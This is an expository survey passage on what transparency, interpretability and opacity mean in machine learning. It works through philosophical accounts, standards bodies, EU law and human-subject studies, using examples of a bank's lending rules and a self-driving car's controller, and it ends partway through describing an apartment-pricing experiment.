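Vaccinated people have half the risk of unvaccinated people within each age group, but a higher risk than unvaccinated people in the whole population, because most vaccinated people are old. A model without an input for age would therefore give vaccination a weight that makes it look harmful. A reader could explain every part of that model correctly and still come to the wrong conclusion about vaccines, as with asthma and pneumonia.

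### Algorithmic transparency

Lipton's third level concerns the training algorithm. Linear models pass because people understand the shape of their error surface, which shows how the loss changes with the parameters. For a model with two parameters, it resembles a landscape whose height at each point is the loss. An ordinary linear model has a landscape shaped like a single bowl, so the way down leads to the same lowest point from any start. Researchers can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even for data they haven't seen. (The proof needs some conditions, for instance that no input merely duplicates another.)

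Deep networks lack algorithmic transparency. Their error surfaces have no simple shape, and two training runs from different starting points can produce different networks. The training methods are powerful, but when Lipton wrote, nobody understood how they worked or could guarantee in advance that they would succeed on a new problem.

Such a guarantee is useful when a system retrains itself on new data without supervision, but it doesn't help anyone understand what the trained model does. A linear model with 10,000 inputs has this kind of guarantee, but nobody could simulate the model.

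### Whether the levels are nested

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues kept the three names but nested the levels, so that every simulatable model is decomposable and every decomposable model is algorithmically transparent. They also broadened algorithmic transparency to include the user's ability to understand how the model gets from an input to an output, but their examples still come from training. They count linear models as transparent because people can understand the error surface, and exclude deep networks because the error surface may be opaque and training relies on heuristics.

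A short rule list is enough to test the nesting. Suppose a bank uses these three rules:

1. If the applicant has missed three or more payments, refuse the loan.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant's debts exceed half of a year's income, refuse the loan.
3. Otherwise, approve the loan.

The program found the list by heuristic search, which doesn't guarantee that the result is the best list or a unique one. It started from a random list, tried changing one condition at a time, kept any change that reduced the number of errors on past loans, and stopped when no single change helped. If the final list gets 12 loans in 100 wrong, a list that differs from it in two conditions might get only 9 wrong. The search would miss that better list if each change alone increased the errors. Another random start might also have led to a different list that gets 12 wrong.

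The list is simulatable because anyone can apply its three rules in seconds, and decomposable because each condition has a plain meaning. The nesting implies that it is also algorithmically transparent, but in Lipton's sense it is not. The nesting holds if algorithmic transparency means only that people can follow the path from input to output, because the list shows that whole path. But then this part of the nesting is close to a truism, since anyone who can work through a model by hand can already follow the path. Under this broader meaning, the reason Barredo Arrieta and colleagues give for excluding deep networks no longer applies, because it concerned training. Deep networks would probably still fail the test, but because nobody can say what their calculations mean.

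The bank's anonymous score does not fit the other part of the nesting, because a person can work through it by hand without knowing what its parts mean. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only decomposable models as potentially simulatable, so under their definition the score would not be simulatable.

Readable models from imperfect searches are common. The CART tree described earlier is one, and nobody could have learned from reading it that a smaller and more accurate tree existed. The missing guarantee can also affect people directly. If the bank repeats its search every month, it may refuse an applicant in March and accept her in April only because the search stopped at a different, equally readable list.

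The broader meaning of algorithmic transparency has spread. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, a survey written partly for people in industry, Belle and Papantonis (2020) define it as the ability to understand the procedure a model follows to generate its output. Their example is the nearest-neighbour method, which finds the stored case most similar to a new one and assigns the new case to the same class. This method involves hardly any training because it simply stores the examples, so it can only illustrate the path from input to output. But when Belle and Papantonis explain why neural networks are not algorithmically transparent, they return to features of training, namely the loss function and the approximate search for good parameters. Readers therefore need to check which meaning a writer intends.

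| Model | Simulatable by hand | Decomposable | Guarantee about training (Lipton) | Clear path from input to output (Barredo Arrieta and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-rule list from a heuristic search | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Depth-20 tree of plain tests from a heuristic search | One decision, but not the whole tree | Yes | No | Yes |
| Linear model with 10,000 named inputs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
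| Linear score on two anonymous columns | Yes | No | Yes | Only the arithmetic |
| Deep network | No | No | No | No |

### Opacity as missing knowledge

Philosophers of science have approached the subject from the other side, by asking what a person fails to know when a process is opaque. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gives the definition that later authors cite most often. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process. It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.)

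Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are usually too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. He considers this new in the history of science because, before the 1940s, nobody could automate the work of applying a theory in a way that made parts of that work completely inaccessible to humans.

By this definition, a process can stop being opaque to someone. The driving rule is opaque to a passenger on Monday but not on Tuesday, after she has read the manual. The definition is also strict, because a process is opaque to anyone who doesn't know even one of its elements, although Humphreys notes that readers can easily construct their own definitions of partial and full opacity.

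It is difficult to say what counts as "relevant", because that depends on both the reader and the kind of process. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof, which one reader may consider an important part of the justification and another may find too trivial to include. A complete printout of the camera network's weights would still leave the network opaque, so the relevant elements must include facts about what the weights do together. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who makes a similar point that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", in which nobody would know how to recognise turbulence or temperature.

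In earlier work, Humphreys described transparency as the ability to break a process down into acceptable steps, and imagined slowing a computation until a person could examine each one. Creel replies that the obstacle is a program's size, not its speed, because people can inspect the code and its logs after the program has finished. Checking a long program line by line might take more than a lifetime, and someone who managed it might still not understand how the steps interact or how much each contributes to the result. People can in principle trace the execution of any program, so traceability can't distinguish transparent programs from opaque ones.

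### Sources of opacity

Humphreys's definition covers every kind of missing knowledge, whatever the cause. In a 2016 paper on machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity:

- secrecy, when a company or government conceals how its system works;
- lack of expertise, when a person has access to the system but can't read code or statistics;
- mismatch of scale, when a model optimises over so many dimensions at once that human reasoning can't follow it.

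*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay on a philosophy blog, objects that Burrell never defines opacity itself, and identifies the mismatch of scale as a variant of Humphreys's idea. The essay also concludes from her paper that policies should depend on the source of the opacity. If the car's manufacturer conceals the stopping rule, it can publish the rule, and it can explain the rule in plain words to passengers who can't read the code. Neither measure helps an engineer who has full access and years of training but still can't explain why the score for "pedestrian" was 0.1.

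### Functional, structural and run transparency

Creel considers only the opacity that troubles skilled people who build and use computer systems, not opacity due to secrecy or lack of expertise. She divides transparency into three kinds of knowledge. Functional transparency is knowledge of a program's algorithm, the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

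Programs produced by artificial evolution often lack functional transparency. In genetic programming, a computer assembles a large pool of program fragments into programs and tests them on a task. It then swaps random parts between the most successful programs, makes random changes, and tests again. People write this procedure but not the final program, which is often long and unintuitive. People may know what class of algorithm the program belongs to without knowing the algorithm itself, even if any programmer could read each instruction.

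Code written by people can be functionally opaque too, as in climate models. These models combine sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. As scientists add components, they have to adjust the model to accommodate them, often with a local fix that programmers call a kludge. A kludge has no theoretical justification, such as giving a better account of how raindrops form, but the model didn't work without it. Creel argues that a model may appear to follow a tidy algorithm while its kludges have altered what it computes.

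She takes this case from Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), who argue in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* that analytic understanding of complex climate models is extremely difficult or even impossible. Lenhard (2018), in *Holism or the Erosion of Modularity*, adds that kludging and tuning are to some extent inevitable in complex simulations and erode the division into modules that was supposed to keep the models manageable.

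Other philosophers question how much this matters in practice. *Fixing High-ECS Models*, a conference abstract, discusses models that gave inappropriate values for climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. It asks whether the complex interactions between modules really undermine scientists' efforts to find the cause and repair the models piece by piece. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, notes that scientists do diagnose errors in such models, and suggests that they may have a tacit working knowledge of how the models behave. If so, experienced people can find faults in a system whose algorithm they can't state. This is more reassuring for the people who maintain a model than for outside inspectors, who can't pick up tacit knowledge from the documentation.

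Code may also fail to do what its algorithm requires. Cosmologists use two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, written in different programming languages. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same mathematical model in both, compared the results, and discovered previously unknown coding errors. Knowing what the packages were supposed to compute had not revealed these errors, so functional transparency doesn't guarantee structural transparency.

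Other faults appear only in a particular run. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons, and an investigator can't detect this by examining the algorithm or the code. Creel also includes problems with the data among these faults. A tool may predict reoffending from the number of past arrests in a country where people of some races are more likely to be arrested for the same crime. To detect the resulting bias, an investigator needs to know both how the police records were produced and how the tool uses them.

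Creel claims that each of the three forms can exist without the others. The cosmology packages support her claim that functional transparency can exist without structural transparency, but her case for the reverse is weaker. She points out that a person could trace the response of every neuron in a small network without learning why it classifies images as it does. But by her own account, structural transparency requires people to understand how the code brings about the result, and a trace alone doesn't give them that understanding. The example shows only that people can trace a program without knowing its algorithm.

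Creel also differs from Lipton and from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues in holding that methods applied after training can increase transparency. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to a black box's outputs near a single input. For a medical system, it might list sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue as the main factors behind a diagnosis of flu. Creel counts this as partial functional transparency for that one decision, though she concedes that the original system never builds such a linear model.

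Creel's other example is a visualisation method from Google. Researchers started with an image of random noise and repeatedly altered it to bring it closer to the network's category "dumbbell". The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with parts of arms attached. The researchers suspected that none of the training images showed a dumbbell without someone holding it. Creel classifies this as run transparency, because the pictures exposed a feature of the training data. She adds that the researchers relied on their own idea of a dumbbell when they decided the arms were a mistake.

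### The three forms in the driving controller

The controller's rule is functionally transparent, since anyone can state exactly how it turns the network's outputs into a decision. For the network, Creel's distinction between two algorithms is useful. Engineers know the algorithm that guides the learning, but they don't know the one that the network has learned, which takes it from pixels to a score for "pedestrian". (She sometimes calls functional transparency "algorithmic transparency", which gives that phrase yet another meaning.)

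Structural transparency is a separate question even for the rule. Suppose the program stores a score of 0 whenever it receives nothing from the network, and the camera software stalls for half a second. Both scores are then 0, neither condition holds, and the car drives on. The program has followed the rule, and nobody could have discovered the danger by reading the rule. An engineer who understood the code would know about the default value and could make the car stop when a score is missing. The code that runs the network may also be short and clear, but she can't learn from reading it how millions of weights together produce the output "pedestrian".

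After a crash, investigators need run transparency. They want to know which image the camera took, what scores the network gave it, and whether the hardware was working. If the log contains a black image because mud covered the lens, they have found the cause without knowing how the network works internally. If the image clearly shows a person and the score is 0.1, they still need to find out what the network has learned. A visualisation like Google's might help. If the pictures for "pedestrian" always included the stripes of a crossing, the engineers would have reason to test the car with people who cross elsewhere.

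### A property of the model or a relation to a person

Some authors treat opacity as a property of the AI system and its operations, while others treat it as a relation that depends on what access a person has to the system. Humphreys's definition is of the second kind, since it makes opacity relative to an agent. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that much of the disagreement about opacity comes from this difference, which authors often leave implicit.

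Greif favours the relational view and describes two ways in which opacity is relative. It is relative to individuals, who differ in what they know and what they want from a model, so there is often no universal standard for which elements are relevant. It is also relative to human beings in general, who can process only certain amounts and kinds of information. Greif takes essential opacity to depend on these shared limits and to last as long as people have no realistic way around them, so it need not hold for every possible mind.

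Other work gives the relational view some support. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues consider linear regression transparent at all three levels, but say non-experts may still need charts or other aids to understand it. According to Greif, Tomsett and colleagues believe that AI practitioners can't agree on what opacity means mainly because it is relative.

Alvarado (2021) disagrees in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, arguing that some of the opacity in computer simulations and machine learning neither arises from agents' limitations nor responds to them. The driving controller suggests why somemight think so. The network would remain opaque even to the best crash investigator in the world, but replacing it with three short rules, if the manufacturer could, would remove the opacity for almost everyone. Since the network is what has to change, it is natural to look for the cause there. A defender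 of the relational view can reply that even the best investigator shares the limits of other humans. That is true, but when everyone concerned has the same limits, only differences between systems can explain why people understand one system and not another.

Greif also discusses a source of opacity unrelated to complexity. The elements of traditional scientific models are like brush strokes in a painting, which may each represent an object, because scientists choose them for their resemblance to some part of what they are studying. The elements of computer models are usually more like letters of the alphabet, which represent nothing until they are part of a word. The same basic operations can model the weather or a street, so a person could understand each operation perfectly without knowing what the model represents. Greif describes this as a problem for the people who have to interpret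 computer models, rather than as a property of the models themselves, and thinks that people can solve it, if at all, only with resources from outside the model.

For this reason he separates knowing how a model operates from knowing how it relates to the world. Florian Boge calls a lack of the first "h-opacity" and a lack of the second "w-opacity". An engineer might one day trace every operation that leads to the output "pedestrian" and still not know which feature of the street the output corresponds to.

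Both views are partly right. The number of leaves in a tree and the existence of a proof that training will converge are the same for everyone, and such facts explain why some models are easier to understand than others. But they don't determine how many leaves are too many, because what counts as "reasonable time" depends on how much time a person has. Under the relational view, a manufacturer could call almost any system transparent by choosing a convenient audience and an easy question, so it should have to name both. For example, the controller is transparent to an engineer who wants to know whether scores of 0.9 and 0.2 will stop the car, but opaque to her when she wants to know why a person on the crossing scored 0.1.

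## Transparency as disclosure

The third manufacturer in the opening comparison called its driving system transparent because it had published its training data and test results. It was using a second sense of the word, common in law and public policy, in which a system is transparent to the extent that information about it reaches the people who need it, whether or not anyone can follow its calculations. The information may cover the system's purpose, its data, how well it works and where it fails.

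### A secret rule list and a published network

A transparent model can still be kept entirely secret. Anyone could apply the bank's three lending rules, but if the bank doesn't disclose them, their simplicity doesn't help an applicant who has been refused. Burrell traced this kind of opacity to secrecy.

An outsider who could submit unlimited invented applications could work out much of the list. To find the debt limit, she would invent an applicant with no missed payments and vary only his debts, halving the range of possible limits with each test. If the limit is between 0% and 100% of a year's income, seven tests would narrow it to a range of less than one percentage point (100 / 2⁷ ≈ 0.8). A real applicant can't search this way because he gets only one answer about one set of figures.

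Now suppose the car's manufacturer publishes everything about the camera network, including its code, weights, training images and test results. Outsiders can run the network, count how many training images show people at night, and check the reported results, but how the network works is no easier to understand than before.

People, including Rudin, call both systems black boxes. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies that publish jointly, separates the two meanings. A "closed box" is a system or model from which a program can obtain only the outputs. An "opaque box" is one without intrinsic interpretability, meaning that its structure and content don't hold its decision process intelligibly. Under these definitions, the bank's secret list is only a closed box, and the published network is only an opaque box.

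### What the standards ask for

In TS 6254, transparency is the property that "appropriate information about the system is communicated to relevant stakeholders". Explainability is the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". ISO/IEC acknowledge that some circles call explainability "interpretability", and state that their concept of explainability does not include transparency.

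The word "communicated" is a deliberate change from "made available" in the older ISO/IEC vocabulary that supplied the definition. A manufacturer that posts its stopping rule on page 600 of an online manual has made it available, but has hardly communicated it to passengers. A second document, ISO/IEC 12792 (2025), keeps "made available" in its main definition, although its introduction describes transparency as stakeholders receiving the information.

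This standard is a catalogue of things an organisation might disclose, at four levels:

- the context, such as effects on workers, consumers and the environment;
- the system, such as its intended purposes, its limitations and the uses its makers rule out;
- the model, such as the type of technology, the algorithm and the procedure for building it;
- the datasets, such as their origin, biases and preparation.

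The catalogue is modular, so one system's documentation can refer to the documentation of another system inside it, which suits mixed systems. The car's manufacturer could document the stopping rule and the controller's intended uses, and refer to a supplier's document for the camera network. A reader would see at once if the supplier's part was missing. A manufacturer that published only its rule would leave most of the model-level and dataset-level entries blank.

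But the definition depends heavily on the word "appropriate". ISO/IEC list reasons for withholding information. Source code may be proprietary, a contract may forbid naming whoever funded a dataset, and figures on the pay of people who label data may intrude on their privacy. An organisation may also weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each disclosure and set the level of transparency it needs. These concessions are reasonable, but they let the organisation with the most to hide make the first judgement about what outsiders should know.

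The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also uses the disclosure sense. Its *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, describes transparency as "the extent to which information about an AI system and its outputs is available" to the people who interact with it, knowingly or not. The information ranges from design decisions and training data to who decided to deploy the system. "Meaningful" transparency also requires information suited to each person's role or knowledge, so it depends partly on understanding as well as disclosure.

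NIST treat explainability and interpretability as separate from transparency and from each other. Explainability is "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", and interpretability is the meaning of the output in the context of the system's intended function. Transparency can show what happened, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the decision means to the user. In the driving controller, a log of the scores shows what happened, and the stopping rule only partly shows how the controller reached its decision. Readers of Lipton could easily misread this framework, because he uses "transparency" for knowledge of the mechanism, which is closer to what NIST call explainability.

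(The framework may change. NIST are revising it, although the changes that the White House requested in 2025 concern misinformation, diversity and climate change.)

IEEE, an engineering association, went further and tried to make transparency measurable and testable. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes its draft standard for autonomous systems, which distinguishes five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The final version, 7001-2021, sets five levels of transparency for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. Assessors can use the levels to grade existing systems, and designers to specify new ones.

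Because each group has a separate scale, a manufacturer can't average a good result for one audience with a bad result for another. Suppose the driving controller shows "stopping for pedestrian" on the dashboard but keeps no record of its scores. It might rate well for passengers but badly for investigators, who would have no record to examine after a crash. The standard therefore requires a claim of transparency to specify its audience. Its levels concern what each group receives, so it belongs with the disclosure definitions, but some of what an investigator needs is information about how the system reached its decision.

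### The EU AI Act

In the European Union's AI Act, transparency is mostly disclosure, but it also includes explainability, which ISO/IEC and NIST keep separate. Recital 27, which restates principles from earlier, non-binding ethics guidelines, defines transparency as developing and using AI systems in a way that "allows appropriate traceability and explainability". The definition also covers making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, informing deployers (the organisations that use it) of its capabilities and limitations, and informing affected people of their rights.

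Article 13 sets the binding duty that providers must design high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". They must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may create risks. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Publishing the weights or using a simple model is not enough by itself, because deployers must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. An opaque network could comply if deployers received enough information to know what its scores mean and when to distrust them.

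The duty is owed to deployers, and not to the people about whom they make decisions. If a bank builds its own lending system, its staff may understand the outputs perfectly while its customers know nothing. (Article 86 separately gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision.)

| Text | What it asks for | Three-rule list, secret from customers | Fully published network |
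|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Information available to people who interact with the system | Not transparent to applicants | Largely transparent, if the information suits its readers |
| ISO/IEC | Appropriate information for relevant stakeholders | Not transparent, unless secrecy counts as appropriate | Transparent, if stakeholders get what is relevant to them |
| IEEE | A separate level for each group | Low for the public; possibly higher for an inspector who sees the list | Possibly higher for investigators than for bystanders |
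| AI Act, Recital 27 | Traceability, explainability and several kinds of notice | Easy to explain, but the bank informs no customers | Well documented, but hard to explain |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers can interpret and properly use the output | Can pass, because the bank's staff know the rules | Fails without usable instructions |

Article 13 does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). These duties would not directly bind the maker of the driving controller, because cars come under separate EU approval rules. The Act only obliges the Commission to take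 its high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules of that kind.

### Systems that only execute rules

Some rule-based systems fall outside the Act. Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It treats the ability to infer as a key characteristic of AI and lists two kinds of techniques that enable it, machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The latter infer from encoded knowledge or a symbolic representation of the task.

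In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the definition of an AI system. They exclude basic data processing that follows explicit, predefined instructions without any learning, reasoning or modelling, such as a database program that filters records by fixed criteria. But they include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, in which programmers encoded doctors' knowledge and the program drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms. People wrote the rules in both cases, but the expert system is supposed to reason with its rules while the database program merely carries them out. It is not obvious when following a chain of if-then statements counts as reasoning.

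Whether the bank's program counts as an AI system depends on where its three rules came from, not on how readable they are. If loan officers wrote the rules and the program merely applies them, it is probably not an AI system, and Article 13 would not apply. If an algorithm learned the same three rules from past loans, the program probably is an AI system, and a high-risk one, because it assesses people's creditworthiness.

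The boundary matters less for a mixed system. The driving controller contains a network that learned from data how to produce its outputs, so the whole system would still meet the definition even with a hand-written rule at the end.

### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers much of what the AI Act leaves out. It applies when a decision made solely by automated means has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, whether or not the program learned its rules. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted these words on 27 February 2025 in Case C-203/22.

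A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had rated her as not creditworthy enough. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, and it resisted, citing trade secrets. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her personal data to reach the result.

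The Court also held that a company does not meet the duty by "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. This reasoning rests on the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people give their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively if they don't understand it. A formula with 200 inputs might be complete and exact but still not show the customer which figure to dispute.

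The Court suggested that one way to comply could be to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The bank might write, "Your debts are 55% of your annual income. At 50%, we would have approved the loan." The applicant can check the first figure against her records and knows what would have changed the answer. The bank can give a true statement of this kind even about a network that nobody understands, because it only has to run the network again with one figure changed. However, the statement gives only one threshold for one applicant, and a different change might also have led to approval.

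The Court's "actually applied" test is stricter than some technical definitions. In TS 6254, ISO/IEC allow an explanation to express a "justification", meaning information sufficient to choose a decision, whether or not it influenced the system. They also accept that an explanation for an end user may favour comprehension over faithfulness. A plausible reason that played no part in a credit score could therefore count as an explanation under the specification but would not meet the Court's test.

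Trade secrets don't automatically override the right. A company that believes the information is protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The customer might therefore receive a usable explanation while only the authority or court sees the formula.

### Seeing and knowing

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without Knowing*, challenge the assumption behind disclosure that people who can see inside a system will understand it and be able to govern it. They list ten limitations of the transparency ideal. Several concern understanding. Disclosure may favour seeing a system over understanding it, some systems are too complex even for their builders to explain, and a system that keeps changing may no longer match what its owners disclosed. An organisation may also release so much material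 that the important part gets lost. Other limitations concern power. Exposing a company's conduct may achieve nothing if nobody can force it to change, and disclosure can leave individuals to find problems and act on them.

They propose instead to look across systems as well as inside them, at the people, institutions and practices that make an algorithm work as it does. For the driving controller, this would mean asking who chose the training images, who decided that the network was good enough, and who had the authority to keep the cars off the road, none of which is recorded in the network's weights.

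Their argument is convincing against treating publication as a substitute for understanding, but less convincing against the claim that disclosure helps hold people responsible. NIST, which was not replying to them, holds that accountability presupposes transparency. It concedes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but points out that it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is. It also considers transparency often necessary to obtain redress when an output is wrong.

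This defence works even where nobody understands the model. Suppose the manufacturer publishes its network and reports that the network detects 98% of pedestrians at night. An investigator runs it on 1,000 new night-time images under the same conditions, and it misses 200 people instead of the expected 20 or so. She doesn't know what any neuron does, but she has strong evidence that the claim is wrong or that the manufacturer's test was too easy. If the company has also disclosed who approved the test, she knows whom to ask. Much of what Ananny and Crawford want to examine, such as who made which decision, would have to come from disclosure.

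Their point about power still holds despite this reply, because someone needs the authority and the money to act on what the company has disclosed. The customer in Case C-203/22 had already won a ruling in Austria that Dun & Bradstreet owed her more information. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling, saying the company had done enough, and she had to go back to court.

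## Interpretability measured by what people can do

Article 13 of the AI Act requires that deployers be able to interpret a high-risk system's output. To check this, a regulator would have to give the system's instructions to some deployers and see whether they could interpret the output, since she couldn't tell by reading the instructions herself. Some researchers measure interpretability in general this way. They give people a model or an explanation, set them a task and count the right answers. The task may be to predict the model's output, to work out how a changed input would affect that output, to notice a mistake, or to do the model's job unaided after studying what it has learned.

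### Kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in 2017 that researchers largely judged interpretability by the principle "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three kinds of evaluation as replacements.

Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and real tasks. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose patients, the researcher watches doctors diagnose patients with it and compares their results with those they get using explanations written by other people. This gives the strongest evidence and costs the most. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, but simplifies the task so that volunteers can replace experts. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output (counterfactual simulation). Functionally-grounded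 evaluation involves no people. The researcher measures a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this best suits kinds of model that have already passed tests with people, since otherwise nobody knows whether the proxy matters to readers.

An application-grounded test of the driving controller would give crash investigators the logs of real crashes and record how often they found the cause. A human-grounded test might tell volunteers which facts the network had reported and ask them whether the car would stop. A functional test might count the conditions in the rule, which has two. The controller would do very well on the second and third tests, but neither tests the network.

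Forward simulation can also mislead, because people can predict many of a model's outputs by working out the right answers themselves. This is why Doshi-Velez and Kim specify that people must predict the model's output whether or not it is correct. Suppose volunteers look at 100 photographs of streets and predict whether the controller would stop, and the controller is right about 98 of them. Someone who knows nothing about the controller but looks for pedestrians and red lights will predict those 98 outputs correctly, so only the two photographs that the controller gets wrong can show whether a volunteer understands it.

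### Predicting an output and the effect of a change

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, avoided this problem by using artificial data with inputs called a, b, c and so on, so nobody could have prior knowledge of them. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried. Each person worked with three models: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a tiny neural network. Participants saw the tree as a diagram. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet that led them through the arithmetic step by step.

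The first question asked what the model would output for a given input, which tests simulatability for a single case. The second changed one input slightly and asked for the new output. Participants could still see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so someone guessing would answer each question correctly about 50% of the time and both correctly about 25% of the time.

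| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Slack and colleagues conclude, as most researchers had assumed, that trees and logistic regression are locally interpretable and neural networks are not. On the original input, however, people did not do significantly better with logistic regression than with the network, so a good enough worksheet lets ordinary people simulate a small network about as well as a model that researchers routinely call interpretable. When the input was changed, people did better with logistic regression, and their answers about the network were statistically indistinguishable from guesses. A person can carry out every step of a calculation without seeing what would happen if one number were different. Even with the trees, more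 than a third of participants got at least one of the two questions wrong.

The same experiment tested a possible proxy, the number of operations that a model performs on an input. In one tree, an input that reached a leaf at depth 5 took 17 operations, and one that reached a leaf at depth 10 took 32. People took longer as the count rose for every type of model, but their accuracy fell clearly only for trees. Nobody could reliably handle the largest networks, and some people spent over half an hour on them. Those networks needed more than 100 operations, while the controller's camera network would need millions.

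Slack and colleagues describe their two tasks as a lower bound on interpretability. If people can't do them, the model isn't locally interpretable, but passing doesn't prove much more than local interpretability. They also argue that the tasks have practical uses. For example, a defence lawyer might want to check that a computer calculated her client's risk score correctly, and then argue that a small correction to his record would have changed it.

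Researchers can test post-hoc explanations in the same way, by comparing people's predictions with and without them. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected more than 2,100 responses to forward and counterfactual tests to isolate the effect of the explanations. LIME's simple local models improved both kinds of prediction on tabular data. A method that explains outputs with prototypes, or representative examples, improved counterfactual predictions, which are about changed inputs, on both tabular data and text. So if interpretability is defined by how well people perform, a post-hoc explanation can make a black box more interpretable, which Rudin's definition rules out.

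However, someone could predict ten outputs correctly from a few hints and still have a false idea of how the model reaches them. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) objects that simulation tasks generally don't present "the whole truth" of a model at once, and that they have a less clear theoretical basis than tests of how accurate a person's mental picture of the model is.

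### The time it takes to use rules

Some rules take much more work to use than others. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested which features of a decision set slow people down in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. To exclude prior knowledge, they asked people to recommend either meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, using rules written by hand to resemble learned ones. Participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked a recommendation against the rules, or said whether changing an observation would affect the recommendation. The researchers recruited 900 people, 150 for each of six experiments, and kept 367, excluding the rest mostly for failing the practice questions.

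New concepts slowed people down the most. A rule set can introduce a concept explicitly, by defining "frail" as "over 80 or recently in hospital" and using "frail" in later rules, or implicitly, by writing out "over 80 or recently in hospital" every time. Each extra concept, in either form, added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, whereas each extra line of rules added about one. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no significant effect, although designers of decision sets had worked to avoid it.

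People were faster when the rules left concepts implicit, by 8 seconds with the meals and 13 with the medicines, although one would expect a named concept to help. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, or that one long line is quicker to work through than two short ones.

None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy, but Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed. They expect that under a time limit, the delays would have led to errors. An extra 20 seconds could matter to a doctor at a bedside, though it would hardly matter to an auditor.

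The layout of the rules also matters, but the preferred layout varies between studies. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared formats on a credit-scoring task. According to Lage and colleagues, people were more accurate with decision tables than with the alternatives and also preferred them. Lage and colleagues also cite a 1992 experiment by Subramanian and colleagues in which people preferred trees to tables for games. The driving rule can take any of these forms without changing what it computes, so such differences come from how people read and what they are trying to do.

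### Noticing the model's mistakes

Many people want interpretable models because they hope to catch errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether interpretable models help with this, in four experiments with 3,800 people. They argue that interpretability cannot be measured directly. Designers can alter factors such as the number of inputs, and researchers can measure how people then behave, so they think interpretability should be judged by users' behaviour.

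Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same apartments, with the same eight features listed, and the same predictions. Only the presentation of the model differed. Some people saw a model that used two features and others one that used all eight, and in each case some saw the formula while others saw a black box. The two-feature formula was:

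price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

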